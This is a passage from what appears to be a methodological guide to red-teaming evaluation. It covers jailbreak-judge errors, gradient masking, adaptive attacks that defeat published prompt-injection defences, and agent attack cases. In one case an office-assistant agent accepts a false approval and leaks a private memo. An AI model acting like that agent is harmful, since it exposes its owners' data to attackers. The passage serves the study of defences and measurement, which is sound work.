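The red team published corrected results in February 2025. The robust accuracy was now 14% on CIFAR-100 and 11% on CIFAR-10.

| Robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Published by the defenders, three self-ensembles combined | 72% | 48% |
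| Published by the defenders, one self-ensemble | 53% | 46% |
| The red team's starting figures | 62% | 48% |
| November 2024 attack, with the bug | 4% | 1% |
| February 2025 attack, corrected | 11% | 14% |
| Fort's preliminary attack on a stronger model | not reported | over 20% |

Fort was right that the original attack violated the threat model, and that the defence did better than 1% once the attack stayed within it. The correction on CIFAR-100, from 1% to 14%, is too large to dismiss. He also checked the result properly, tracing the discrepancy to particular lines of code and publishing the sizes of the changes round by round.

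The red team was right that the defence is much weaker than its published results suggested. The team's corrected attack removed more than two-thirds of the claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and more than four-fifths on CIFAR-10. Fort himself tested a stronger model, which used all 54 layers of a large network called ResNet152, and measured just over 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, less than half the published figure. He calls this result preliminary, and a better attack could only lower it.

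The defenders' original tests also showed a sign of being too weak. The red team checked the original evaluation with a test that plants a weakness an attack ought to find, and the evaluation passed only 60% of the time. So the 72% and 48% were unreliable even before anyone produced a better attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had run AutoAttack "without any tuning against them for fairness", which is reasonable for a comparison on a public leaderboard, but an attacker who knows the defence has no reason to avoid such tuning.

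Both sides therefore drew their conclusions too early. The defenders accepted a high robust accuracy before anyone had tested the design with an attack adapted to it. The red team accepted a robust accuracy near zero before checking its saved images. Its general verdict ("not robust") was premature but turned out to be right, while its specific figures of 1% and 4% were wrong.

It is harder to tell whether any useful protection remains. On CIFAR-10, a program that labelled every picture "cat" would score 10% under any attack, because a tenth of the pictures are cats. A robust accuracy of 11% is hardly better, although the defended classifier is far more useful when nobody is attacking it. On CIFAR-100, giving every picture the same label would score only 1%, so a robust accuracy of 14% suggests that the defence makes some attacks fail.

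Fort raises another objection, which would apply even to a correct attack. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of labels. The audience mostly chose the same labels as the classifier, "road" for a picture of a house and "mountain" for a picture of the sea. If a change within the limit makes a house look like a road to people, it seems unfair to count the classifier's answer as an error.

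The evidence for this objection is thin. It consists of only two pictures, presumably chosen because they were striking, and the audience had to choose from a limited list. The pictures are also so small that people might misread some of them even without an attack. A proper test would show people a random sample of the successful attacks, mixed with unaltered pictures, and count how often their answers changed. Until somebody does that, the objection may apply to a few of the defence's failures, but there is no good reason to think it applies to most of them.

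### Which version the red team attacked

The published 72% came from three self-ensembles combined. In the corrected *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, the red team notes that the defenders' best results came from larger, unreleased models. According to Fort, the red team attacked a version based on a quick public demonstration. That version's starting figure on CIFAR-100, 48%, matched the published one, so a reader could easily assume the two models were the same.

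The attack therefore never tested the model that scored 72%, and citing the dispute as "from 72% to 11%" compares two different models. In the defenders' own tests, combining three self-ensembles raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53% to 72%, which gives some idea of how much the difference could matter. However, each figure comes from only 128 images and has a standard error of roughly 4 percentage points. Both also come from the same standard attacks that had trouble with the strength test. Combining three models may add much less against an attack designed for the combination.

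A defender who wants to object that the red team attacked the wrong version should release the right one. If that version stays private, the red team can only attack the closest one available and name it in the verdict, as in "the public demonstration version falls to 11% on CIFAR-10". Outsiders can then reasonably doubt the larger private model, since it uses the same method, but they can't say that anyone has broken it.

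A company testing a product has an easier job here than academic researchers because it can insist on receiving the version it will use. It should still run that version on ordinary inputs first. If a copy of the mail filter blocks far more legitimate mail than the seller reports, or far less malicious mail, somebody has probably set it up wrongly, and an attack on it will reveal little about the real product.

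### Access, baselines and repetition

Access was not a serious issue in the image dispute, because attacks that follow gradients need to see inside the model, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented their method as a defence against attackers who can. Access is much more likely to cause trouble with a commercial product. Testers often have administrator accounts, internal documents and debugging tools, and an attack can come to depend on one of these without anyone intending it. For example, a red team might use the filter's scores to choose its best email, then send only that email from an outside account. The search would violate the threat model even though the final step followed it. The company should therefore make the team repeat the whole search with only an outsider's access, and count every attempt, including the failed ones, towards the limit of 100.

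The two baselines in the fourth check measure different things. Running the classifier without an attack shows how many errors it makes anyway. One self-ensemble labelled only about 66% of unaltered CIFAR-100 pictures correctly, so its robust accuracy of 46% meant that the standard attacks had lowered its accuracy by about 20 points. The other 34 points of error were ordinary mistakes. If the version that the red team attacked had a similar starting accuracy, the corrected attack lowered it by about 52 points.

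Removing the defence shows how much it contributes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan averaged the predictions of ten ordinary classifiers and attacked this ensemble within the same limit of 8. Robust accuracy fell to about 0%. The networks and attacks were different, so this is only a rough comparison for the corrected 14% and 11%, but it suggests the defence isn't completely useless.

Repeating the test matters more than usual for this defence because it adds random noise to every picture, so an altered picture may fool it once and fail the next time. In the defenders' results for three combined self-ensembles on CIFAR-100, the main figure is 48%, which they describe as the accuracy when the classifier sees the attacked pictures again. The figure beside one of the two attacks is only 37%. Presumably, a picture counts as a successful attack in the lower figure if it fooled the classifier during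 the search, even if it later failed.

Either way of counting can be right, depending on how many tries the attacker gets. An attacker who can submit the same picture a thousand times needs it to work only once, but an attacker with a single try needs it to work reliably. The threat model should specify which attacker the defence is meant to stop, and the team should choose the counting rule before it sees the results.

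The number of repetitions needed depends on the claim. A few may be enough to show that an attack exists, but to support a figure such as 14%, the team has to repeat the whole evaluation and report how much the result varies. The corrected *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* includes ten repeat runs, the accuracy with no attack, and results from a separate attack by a second team. The second team's attack is the most valuable addition, because ten runs of the November code would all have had the same bug and so produced similar results.

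### When nobody can run the attack

Some attacks can't yet be run. On 10 April 2024, *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) announced an algorithm that would efficiently solve certain problems in cryptography on a large quantum computer, but nobody had a machine that could run it. In *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, Schneier (2024) advised suspicion because people can't properly test a claim about a quantum algorithm's speed until they can code the algorithm and run it.

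The paper centres on a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. Someone chooses a list of *n* secret whole numbers and publishes *m* linear equations involving them. The arithmetic wraps around at a number *q*, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12, and each answer is off by a small random amount. Anyone could recover the secret from exact answers by the elimination method taught in school, but nobody knows an efficient method that copes with the errors for suitable choices of *n*, *q* and the size of the errors. Most of the encryption and signature schemes that NIST has selected to withstand quantum computers depend on problems of this kind.

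Chen claimed to solve LWE in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the quantities involved. The algorithm needs the wrap-around number *q* to be very large compared with the errors. If *β* is the typical size of the errors, *q* must be at least about *β*⁴*m*², ignoring some smaller factors.

Earlier results connect LWE to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Because of this connection, the algorithm would also estimate the shortest distance between two grid points to within a factor of about *n*⁴·⁵, where *n* is now the number of dimensions. The best earlier efficient methods, quantum or otherwise, guaranteed only a factor that grows almost exponentially with *n*.

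Chen didn't claim to have broken the schemes NIST had chosen. Even with errors of constant size, the algorithm needs *q* to be of the order of *n*², which is about 590,000 for the middle version of Kyber (*n* = 768), the main encryption scheme. Kyber's *q* is 3,329. But a modest improvement might have closed that gap, and Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, thought a correct proof would leave the main lattice schemes in a precarious position.

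Public checking began on the day the paper appeared. D P (2024) asked on a mailing list for NIST's project, in the thread *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, whether the algorithm was valid and how much risk it posed. Most early replies addressed the risk. Participants checked the parameters of particular schemes against Chen's conditions and argued about whether the algorithm applied to one of them, Dilithium. Divesh Aggarwal objected that this was premature and that checking the proof was most important.

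It was probably worth checking both the algorithm and whether particular schemes met the attack's conditions. Few people can check a new quantum algorithm, but many cryptographers can check whether a scheme meets stated conditions. Smart (2024), in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, made the second check, clearly warning that he was no expert on quantum algorithms and that the paper might contain errors. On 15 April he concluded that the attack, if correct, didn't apply to Kyber or Dilithium but apparently did apply to BGV, a scheme for computing on encrypted data. Two days later, after studying the conditions more closely and corresponding with Chen, he concluded that BGV wasn't affected either. People who relied on these schemes could therefore conclude that they faced no immediate emergency even if the proof was sound.

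Meanwhile, Shmueli (2024) argued in *A Note on Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* that Chen's algorithm required an impossible choice of numbers. Chen had called for up to roughly log *n* whole numbers, none larger than log *n* and no two sharing a common factor, but there aren't enough such numbers. If log *n* is 20, for example, only eight primes are available (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), so the algorithm can use at most eight such numbers above 1.

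Shmueli said that the objection applied only to the current version and that changing the conditions might answer it. Chen replied that it wasn't a real problem. Smart had trouble with the same group of conditions and describes two possible repairs, which are to allow somewhat larger numbers or to use a fixed quantity of them. Shmueli withdrew the note on 19 April. A critic who had declared the algorithm dead because of this objection would have been correct, but only because the algorithm had a different flaw.

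Roughly a week after the paper appeared, Aaronson asked leading experts about it, and none was ready to give a verdict. The algorithm had nine steps and used tools unfamiliar in this area. Hans Heum, whose research spans lattices and quantum algorithms, set up an online group where specialists in both fields could work through the paper together. The group attracted 400 members in two days.

On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step, which wrongly assumed that a pattern in the quantum state repeated at a certain interval. Chen announced the same day that he didn't know how to fix the error and that the main claim no longer held. He left the rest of the paper up, hoping others could use its techniques.

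The withdrawal came eight days after the announcement, which is fast for a proof this complex. It helped that Chen had set out each step in enough detail for strangers to check, and that two people found the same error separately, since a single objection might have ended as Shmueli's did. A 2016 attempt at a related problem, by Lior Eldar and Peter Shor, ended in much the same way. According to one of Aaronson's commenters, it seemed plausible for about a day, until Oded Regev pointed out the mistake.

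Once the algorithm was withdrawn, lattice problems again had no known efficient quantum attack, as on 9 April, and there was still no proof that one is impossible.

Nobody could run the full algorithm, but people could simulate parts of it on an ordinary computer. Chen had simulated a tiny two-dimensional case and published the code and pictures of the quantum states. That demonstration covered only steps 1 to 8, and the fatal error was in step 9.

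## Checking that the counted successes are real

An attack can keep to every limit and still be scored wrongly. Red-teamers have to judge from what the system did whether each attempt succeeded, and a team that makes thousands of attempts usually leaves this to a program. If the program counts failures as successes, the defence looks more broken than it is.

### How a judge labels an attempt

When the target is a language model, the judge usually receives the harmful request and the model's response. It returns a yes or no, or a score that the team compares with a threshold. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared three common designs:

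- A keyword rule counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list.
- A trained classifier gives the response a risk score, which it has learned from people's preferences between pairs of answers.
- A general language model, here Qwen3-30B, follows written instructions. It decides whether the response is a refusal and, if not, rates how specific and convincing it is.

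The researchers ran eight attacks on three small models, with 50 harmful requests per model. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The keyword rule counted 96.0% of the attack's attempts as successes, the classifier 62.7% and Qwen3 2.7%. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier, and last under Qwen3.

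The researchers then read the 50 final responses from one of the models. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help to an attacker. The keyword rule was clearly wrong about those. Qwen3 may be wrong about the rest, since nobody checked its labels systematically. It can also be more lenient than the keyword rule. On one model, it scored an attack based on persuasion at 100%, against 92% for the keyword rule.

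### How false successes add up over many tries

Many studies count a goal as achieved if the judge flags any one of the responses. Suppose the email assistant never reveals a customer's address, and the red team sends it *K* emails in pursuit of one goal. Let *f* be the judge's false-positive rate, the share of failed attempts that it wrongly labels as successes. It labels a single failure correctly with probability 1 − *f*. If its mistakes are independent of one another, it labels all *K* failures correctly with probability (1 − *f*)ᴷ. The chance of at least one false success is therefore

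1 − (1 − *f*)ᴷ.

With *f* = 2% and *K* = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A team with 100 goals would report achieving about 87 of them against a defence that had never failed.

| Judge's false-positive rate | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |

To keep the chance of counting at least one false success below 5% over 100 failed tries, the judge can mislabel only about one failure in 2,000. The chance of at least one real success from an attack that works occasionally grows with the number of tries in the same way, so a high success rate over many tries may come from an unreliable attack or an unreliable judge.

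Independence is a strong assumption because mistakes often cluster. If the assistant gives the same reply to every email, the judge will make the same mistake every time or not at all, and the chance of a false success stays at 2% however many emails the team sends. The error rate can also differ between goals. Suppose half the goals never confuse the judge and the other half confuse it 4% of the time. The average is still 2%, but after 100 tries the judge will produce a false success on about 49% of the goals instead of 87%.

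The error can also be larger than the formula predicts. Some attacks use the judge's score to choose the next attempt. This favours responses that fool the judge, so *f* may rise as the search goes on.

The company can measure the whole procedure instead of guessing. It could connect the assistant to a mailbox with no customer addresses in it, let the team make its usual 100 attempts per goal, and count the goals that the judge marks as achieved, all of which would be false successes.

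Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest how large the effect can be. They sent each of the 50 requests unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times, at a common default setting for randomness. The keyword rule found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% and Qwen3 for 50%. One of the researchers read the responses and put the figure at roughly 42%. That reading was informal and had no written criteria, but it suggests that more than half of the keyword rule's successes were false, and that many of the requests did get a harmful answer when repeated often enough. The 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues measured in their similar experiment with the same model may also include both false and real successes.

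### How judge errors change the ranking of attacks

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest human check of flagged responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They tried 100 harmful requests on four open models using five methods, including simply asking. An automatic judge screened the outputs, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully compliant). Scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

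This was a generous standard, since partial compliance was enough and the instructions didn't have to work. Even so, people rated only 1,437 of the flagged outputs harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, but the two percentages seem to have been swapped. Its remark that outputs became rarer towards the harmful end of the scale fits the counts.)

A judge's precision is the share of the outputs it flags that are real successes. The researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision on that attack. In their main example, this moved an attack called Best-of-N from first place to last. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the output that the judge rates most harmful, so the judge has far more chances to make a mistake than with the other attacks.

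The multiplication is right for an attack that stops at its first flagged output, but it can underestimate one that collects many, because a single real success is enough. With a precision of 22%, a goal with one flagged output has a 22% chance of being a real success, and a goal with ten independent flagged outputs has about a 92% chance. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each goal. This helps less if the outputs are nearly identical, since the judge may be wrong about all of them for the same reason. The reversal is good evidence that uncorrected rankings are unreliable, but weaker evidence that Best-of-N is the worst of the five.

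Falsely counted successes can also make a defence look weaker than it is. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), the attack success rate against a model protected by the Circuit Breakers defence was 36.7% according to the judge, but 11.7% after people reviewed every flagged output.

Adding more judges may not solve the problem. For several requests, Schwinn and colleagues found that their judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. One judge labelled an output correctly only 17% of the time when all the other judges had mislabelled it.

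### How accurate current judges are

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six widely used judges on two sets of responses that people had already labelled. One set has 400 responses, including refusals. The other has 330 responses, with no refusals and 73 labelled successes. Five of the judges normally rely on a general language model, so Mu gave all five the same one.

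JADES was the best judge on both sets. It splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one. It wrongly labelled 5.8% of the failures in the first set as successes, and 3.9% in the second. These rates are good for a single response, but with *f* = 3.9%, the chance of at least one false success over 100 independent failed attempts is 98%. That chance would be lower wherever most responses are plain refusals, which are easier to label.

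A judge can also produce a plausible overall success rate while mislabelling many responses. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives one overall verdict on each response, labelled 85.5% of the second set correctly. Mu's figures imply that it flagged 85 responses as successes, of which 55 were real and 30 were not, and that it missed 18 other real successes. It would therefore have given a success rate of 26%, close to the true 22%, even though more than a third of the successes it counted were false.

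Mu's comparison may favour some of the six judges, because each set comes from researchers who had also proposed one of them. The first set comes from the creators of JADES, so JADES's lead on the second set is more convincing.

These results look much better than Schwinn and colleagues' claim that judges do little better than a coin flip. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark agreed with people on 88% of Mu's first set. In Schwinn and colleagues' tests, it correctly judged only 45% of one model's answers to plain requests and 58% of another's. Most of the difference probably comes from how the responses were chosen. Schwinn and colleagues used only outputs that another judge had already flagged, and balanced them so that half were harmful. That removed the obvious refusals, on which any judge does well. The coin-flip comparison is fair for contested outputs, but not for all outputs.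 However, an attack that searches thousands of outputs for the most promising one will mostly produce contested ones.

Judges built for a particular benchmark can also make large errors. MLCommons, an industry consortium, combined several models into one judge for a test of eight AI models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge rated 16.4% of hazardous answers safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous. The consortium had chosen settings to miss few hazardous answers, which tends to produce more false alarms.

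The researchers estimated these errors from 859 responses labelled by people. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 and agreed well on whether an answer was unsafe (0.88 on the researchers' agreement measure), but one person labelled the rest. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in that person's labels.

### When the judge misses real successes

A judge that misses real successes makes a defence look stronger than it is. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority votes of three human annotators on 596 responses. Gao's figures imply that the annotators considered 270 of the responses (45%) harmful. The table shows the success rate each judge would have reported, and that rate multiplied by the judge's precision.

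| Judge | Real successes it recognised | Rate it would report | Rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 3% | 3% |

The multiplication works well for the classifier, whose main fault is counting false successes. It doesn't help with the two Qwen judges, because it removes false successes but can't add back the real ones they missed. A team using the smallest model would have reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

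The last three judges are small general models, and Gao didn't refine their instructions, so a larger model with refined instructions might do much better. The results still show that a judge with high precision (94% for Qwen2.5-7B) can be nearly useless for measuring a success rate.

When a team tries each goal several times and counts the attack as successful if the judge flags any response, a single false alarm is enough to make a failed attack count as a success. A missed success does little harm if the attack succeeds several times, because the judge would have to miss every success to get the result wrong. Missed successes therefore matter most when the team makes only one attempt per goal.

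### Progress towards a goal

Attacks on AI agents, which can send messages and change files, are also hard to judge because an agent may cooperate for several steps without giving the attacker what they want. *GreyZone* defines the attacker's goal in advance and checks the application's records to see whether it was met. The checking program has access that the attacker lacks, and it doesn't rely on the attack tool's report of success. The table gives more detail on the two cases described earlier.

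| | Letta Code, a coding agent | Clawith, an office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Get a secret credential posted in a discussion | Get any of three figures or contacts from a private memo |
| Messages allowed | 10 | 5 |
| Progress | The agent tested the secret key on a server and reported the result | The agent accepted a claimed approval and asked a second agent for the memo's contents |
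| Goal reached? | No. None of the ten replies contained a known credential | Yes. All three items appeared in a group message and a shared file |

In the Clawith case, the agent accepted the false approval in the fourth round, but the memo's contents didn't leak until the fifth. A report should describe the useful warnings for the owner in both transcripts, but only the Clawith attack should be counted as a success.

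Whether an attack succeeded or only made progress depends on the test's stated goal. The coding agent refused to reveal the key but gave out its length and part of its hash, a value computed from the key. That didn't meet the test's criterion for success. A company that considers even part of a hash confidential would have to include it in the criterion before testing starts.

A search for an exact credential may also miss one that the agent has encoded or split between two messages, so the team should search for those forms too. These two runs with one attack tool are enough to illustrate the distinction, but not to estimate how often agents stop short of the attacker's goal.

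### Checking and correcting the count

A team can catch most of these errors with four steps.

1. Write the success criterion before seeing any results. Maple and colleagues couldn't always reproduce published success rates, partly because "success" may mean that the model didn't refuse, that it tried to answer, or that it gave the attacker what the request asked for. Their own standard scores separately whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it provides practical help. For most types of harm, the top score on either is a violation.
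2. Choose an outcome that someone can observe, such as data leaving the system or a change to a file. For the email assistant, the company could create a fictional customer with a unique address and search outgoing mail for it. A judge that reads only the text of a reply might count an invented address as a leak, but this search would not. If the email never reached the assistant, the team should record a failed test, since the defence had nothing to resist.
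3. Have people check a random sample of the judged successes and another of the judged failures, without telling them which is which.
4. Use the results of that check to correct the rate.

The third step needs a sample of judged successes to find false ones and a sample of judged failures to find successes the judge missed. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests a safeguard for AI agents, checked equal numbers of each against records of what the agent had done. An agent that merely read malicious text didn't count as compromised. People agreed with one judge 94% of the time and with the other 98%, and in every disagreement the judge had counted a failed attack as a success.

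For the fourth step, suppose the judge flags 200 of 1,000 attempts. People check 100 of the flagged attempts and find 70 are real successes. They also check 100 of the other 800 and find two successes the judge missed. The best estimate of real successes is 200 × 0.70 + 800 × 0.02 = 156, so the corrected rate is 15.6% instead of 20%. The 16 estimated missed successes are extrapolated from only two cases, so the team should also give a range.

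A team that already knows the judge's error rates can instead solve the earlier formula for the measured rate, *p* = *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*), where *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The true rate is then

*α* = (*p* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with *t* and *f* estimated from human-labelled responses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). If *t* is 90%, *f* is 5% and the judge's reported rate is 20%, the true rate is about 17.6%.

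*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. The formula divides by the difference between *t* and *f*, which is then small. If *t* is 60% and *f* is 40%, an error of 2 percentage points in the measured rate becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected one.

The correction can also fail when the error rates were measured on responses unlike those being corrected. The MLCommons judge flagged 18.65% of answers under attack. Putting its published error rates into the formula gives an estimated true rate of about −42%, which is impossible. A judge that wrongly flags 37.9% of safe answers should flag at least about that share of all answers, even if none is hazardous. So the error rates measured on the 859 labelled responses can't apply to the whole benchmark. The labelled responses were probably harder to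 judge than the benchmark's answers, many of which may have been plain refusals. A team should take its sample from the run it is trying to correct, with a separate sample for each attack and each defence it wants to compare.

If the team reports the share of goals achieved, human reviewers can check the outputs the judge flagged as successes for each goal, stopping when they find a real one. They count the goal only if they find one. This removes false successes however many tries the attack made, as long as the reviewers are right. To estimate how many goals the judge missed, they also have to read a sample of outputs from goals with no flags.

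## Checking a verdict that the attack no longer works

If attack emails fail to get a customer's address past the mail filter, the log doesn't show whether the filter was strong or the emails were weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because someone made a correctable mistake in applying them. A team that wants to report "holds" therefore has to show that its attack would have found a weakness if there had been one.

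Most of what people know about doing this comes from image classifiers, where researchers have spent years publishing defences and attacking each other's.

### Gradient masking

Projected gradient descent, the search method described earlier, works like a hiker trying to reach the bottom of a valley in thick fog. She can't see the bottom, so she feels the slope with her feet, steps downhill and repeats. Her position corresponds to the picture, her height to the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and the slope to the gradient.

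Now suppose someone cuts the hillside into flat terraces. The hiker feels no slope and stops, although the valley is still there. Gradient masking can stop an attack in the same way. The defence leaves the attack no useful gradient to follow, but the changes that would fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker who searches differently can find them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence's design can cause this, often without the designer intending it. They also give a way round each:

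- The defence includes a step such as rounding the pixel values, which makes the gradient missing or wrong. The attacker works out the downhill direction as if the rounding were absent, or replaced by something smooth, and then checks the result with the rounding in place.
- The defence changes each picture at random, so the slope differs every time. The attacker averages it over many random draws.
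- The defence runs such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid the chain.

### Two rounds of attacks on published defences

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine supposedly withstood attackers with full knowledge of the classifier, but seven relied on masked gradients. Within the limits that each defence's designers had set, the new attacks cut robust accuracy to 9% or less for six of those seven, and to 55% for the other.

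The remaining two defences used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked pictures until it labels them correctly. The better one kept a robust accuracy of 47%, and Athalye and colleagues did not dispute its designers' claims. The designers had also run all the checks for gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of designers who tested their new defences with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked 13 recent defences, almost all of which had been through such tests, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of a model without the defence. They contacted the designers of all 13. One team never replied, and the others acknowledged that the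 attacks worked.

The new attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and used only well-known tools. A common mistake had been to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

Another common mistake was to score attacks by the wrong measure. Suppose a program that attacks the mail filter gets a higher score when the filter rates its emails as less suspicious. It could get a perfect score by sending a blank email, which passes the filter and achieves nothing. Running the program for longer would not help, because even a perfect score doesn't mean the attack succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues found faults of this kind in several of the original tests.

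They chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. They also don't claim that the underlying techniques are worthless. Some version of a technique might still help, but its designers would need to test it against a strong adaptive attack to show that.

### Twelve defences of language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported a similar exercise for defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They argue that testing had become worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier, because designers mostly reused fixed lists of old attacks or ran general attack programs with little computing power.

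The researchers attacked 12 defences. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter inputs or outputs, and some rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. The researchers used four kinds of attack: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search in which a language model suggests changes, and human attackers. In all four, the attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores the results and uses the best inputs to design the next ones. For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks that seemed most likely to work. In the reinforcement-learning attacks, the attacking model also received the defence's description from the paper that proposed it.

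Attack success was above 90% for most of the 12 defences, although the designers of most had reported rates near zero. For MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, the rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against Circuit Breakers on every goal tried, while a different attack, mentioned earlier, had a success rate of only 11.7%. The two tests may differ in other ways, but anyone who judged Circuit Breakers by the lower figure would have badly overestimated its strength.

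The table shows results for seven defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles email, calendars and similar tasks. The fixed attack is a standard text supplied with the benchmark. The search attack succeeds in a scenario if at least one of up to 800 tries works.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
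|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A team that used only this attack could have put any filter in front of the model, even one that did nothing, and reported that it stopped every attempt. That report would have been misleading, because the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the undefended model.

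The search program also missed attacks that people found. More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and 29 combinations of task, model and defence appeared in both the competition and the search. The program succeeded on 20 of these (69%), and at least one person succeeded on each of the 29. If the program had been the only attacker, the team would have wrongly reported that the defence held in nine cases. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination and the program had a single run. Among those who tried all 29, the best individual succeeded on 75%, only slightly more than the program.

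The researchers checked all the attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited the scoring. Against StruQ, a defence that trains a model to separate instructions from data, the attacking program could raise its score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defence.

The researchers warn that their figures may not be comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original test. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model printed a set phrase, while one on AgentDojo had to make an agent carry out a harmful action. The researchers also deliberately allowed large budgets. The 12 defences don't represent everything available, since the researchers left out some, such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. They did so because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. Those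 defences suit fewer tasks, but they are a good reason not to conclude from the results that no defence works.

### Warning signs of a weak attack

A team can sometimes discover that its attack is bad without having a better one, because an attack that works properly would never, or almost never, produce certain results. Most of the signs in this table come from Athalye and colleagues.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Likely explanation |
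|---|---|---|
| An attack with many steps does worse than one with a single step | The longer search can do everything the shorter one can | The search is getting stuck |
| Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate | Every small change is still available, along with many others | The attack isn't using the room it has |
| The classifier is more accurate under attack than without one | An attacker could do better by leaving the picture alone | The search is moving in the wrong direction |
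| An attack with no limit on changes still fails | It could replace the picture altogether | The attack or its code is broken |
| An attacker who sees only the outputs beats one who sees everything | The second attacker could ignore the extra information | The gradients are misleading |
| Random changes succeed where the search failed | A working attack exists and the search missed it | The search is looking in the wrong places |

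The first sign needs care, because more effort should eventually stop helping. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate rises. If it does, the team stopped too early. If it doesn't, the search has gone as far as it can, which is a good sign only if it also clearly outperforms a single step. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 tries. They suspect several separate searches would have found more than a single longer search would.

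Each of these signs is good evidence that an attack is weak, but an attack that shows none of them may also be weak. Carlini and colleagues say that a useless defence could probably satisfy every item on their own longer checklist, and that some of the strongest defences known at the time did not satisfy them all.

Several of the signs apply outside image classification. When the company runs the attack with the mail filter switched off, it could also instruct the assistant to obey every email it receives. If the team's program still fails, the fault is probably in the program.

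### SABRE: four releases and four breaks

In 2024, IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted a defence called SABRE, by Diallo and Patras. SABRE cleans up an input before an ordinary classifier labels it. Carlini (2024) points out in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that the published results already contained several of the signs above.

On a set of spoken commands, the classifier was right 83.57% of the time without an attack and 95.68% of the time under a 20-step attack. In another test, the attacker could change every value by half its full range, which is enough to produce the uniform grey square mentioned earlier. The reported accuracy was still about 93%, so the attack must have been faulty.

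Carlini found the cause in the code, and the defence's designers responded with a new version. This happened three times.

| Release | What hid the weakness | Carlini's change to the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
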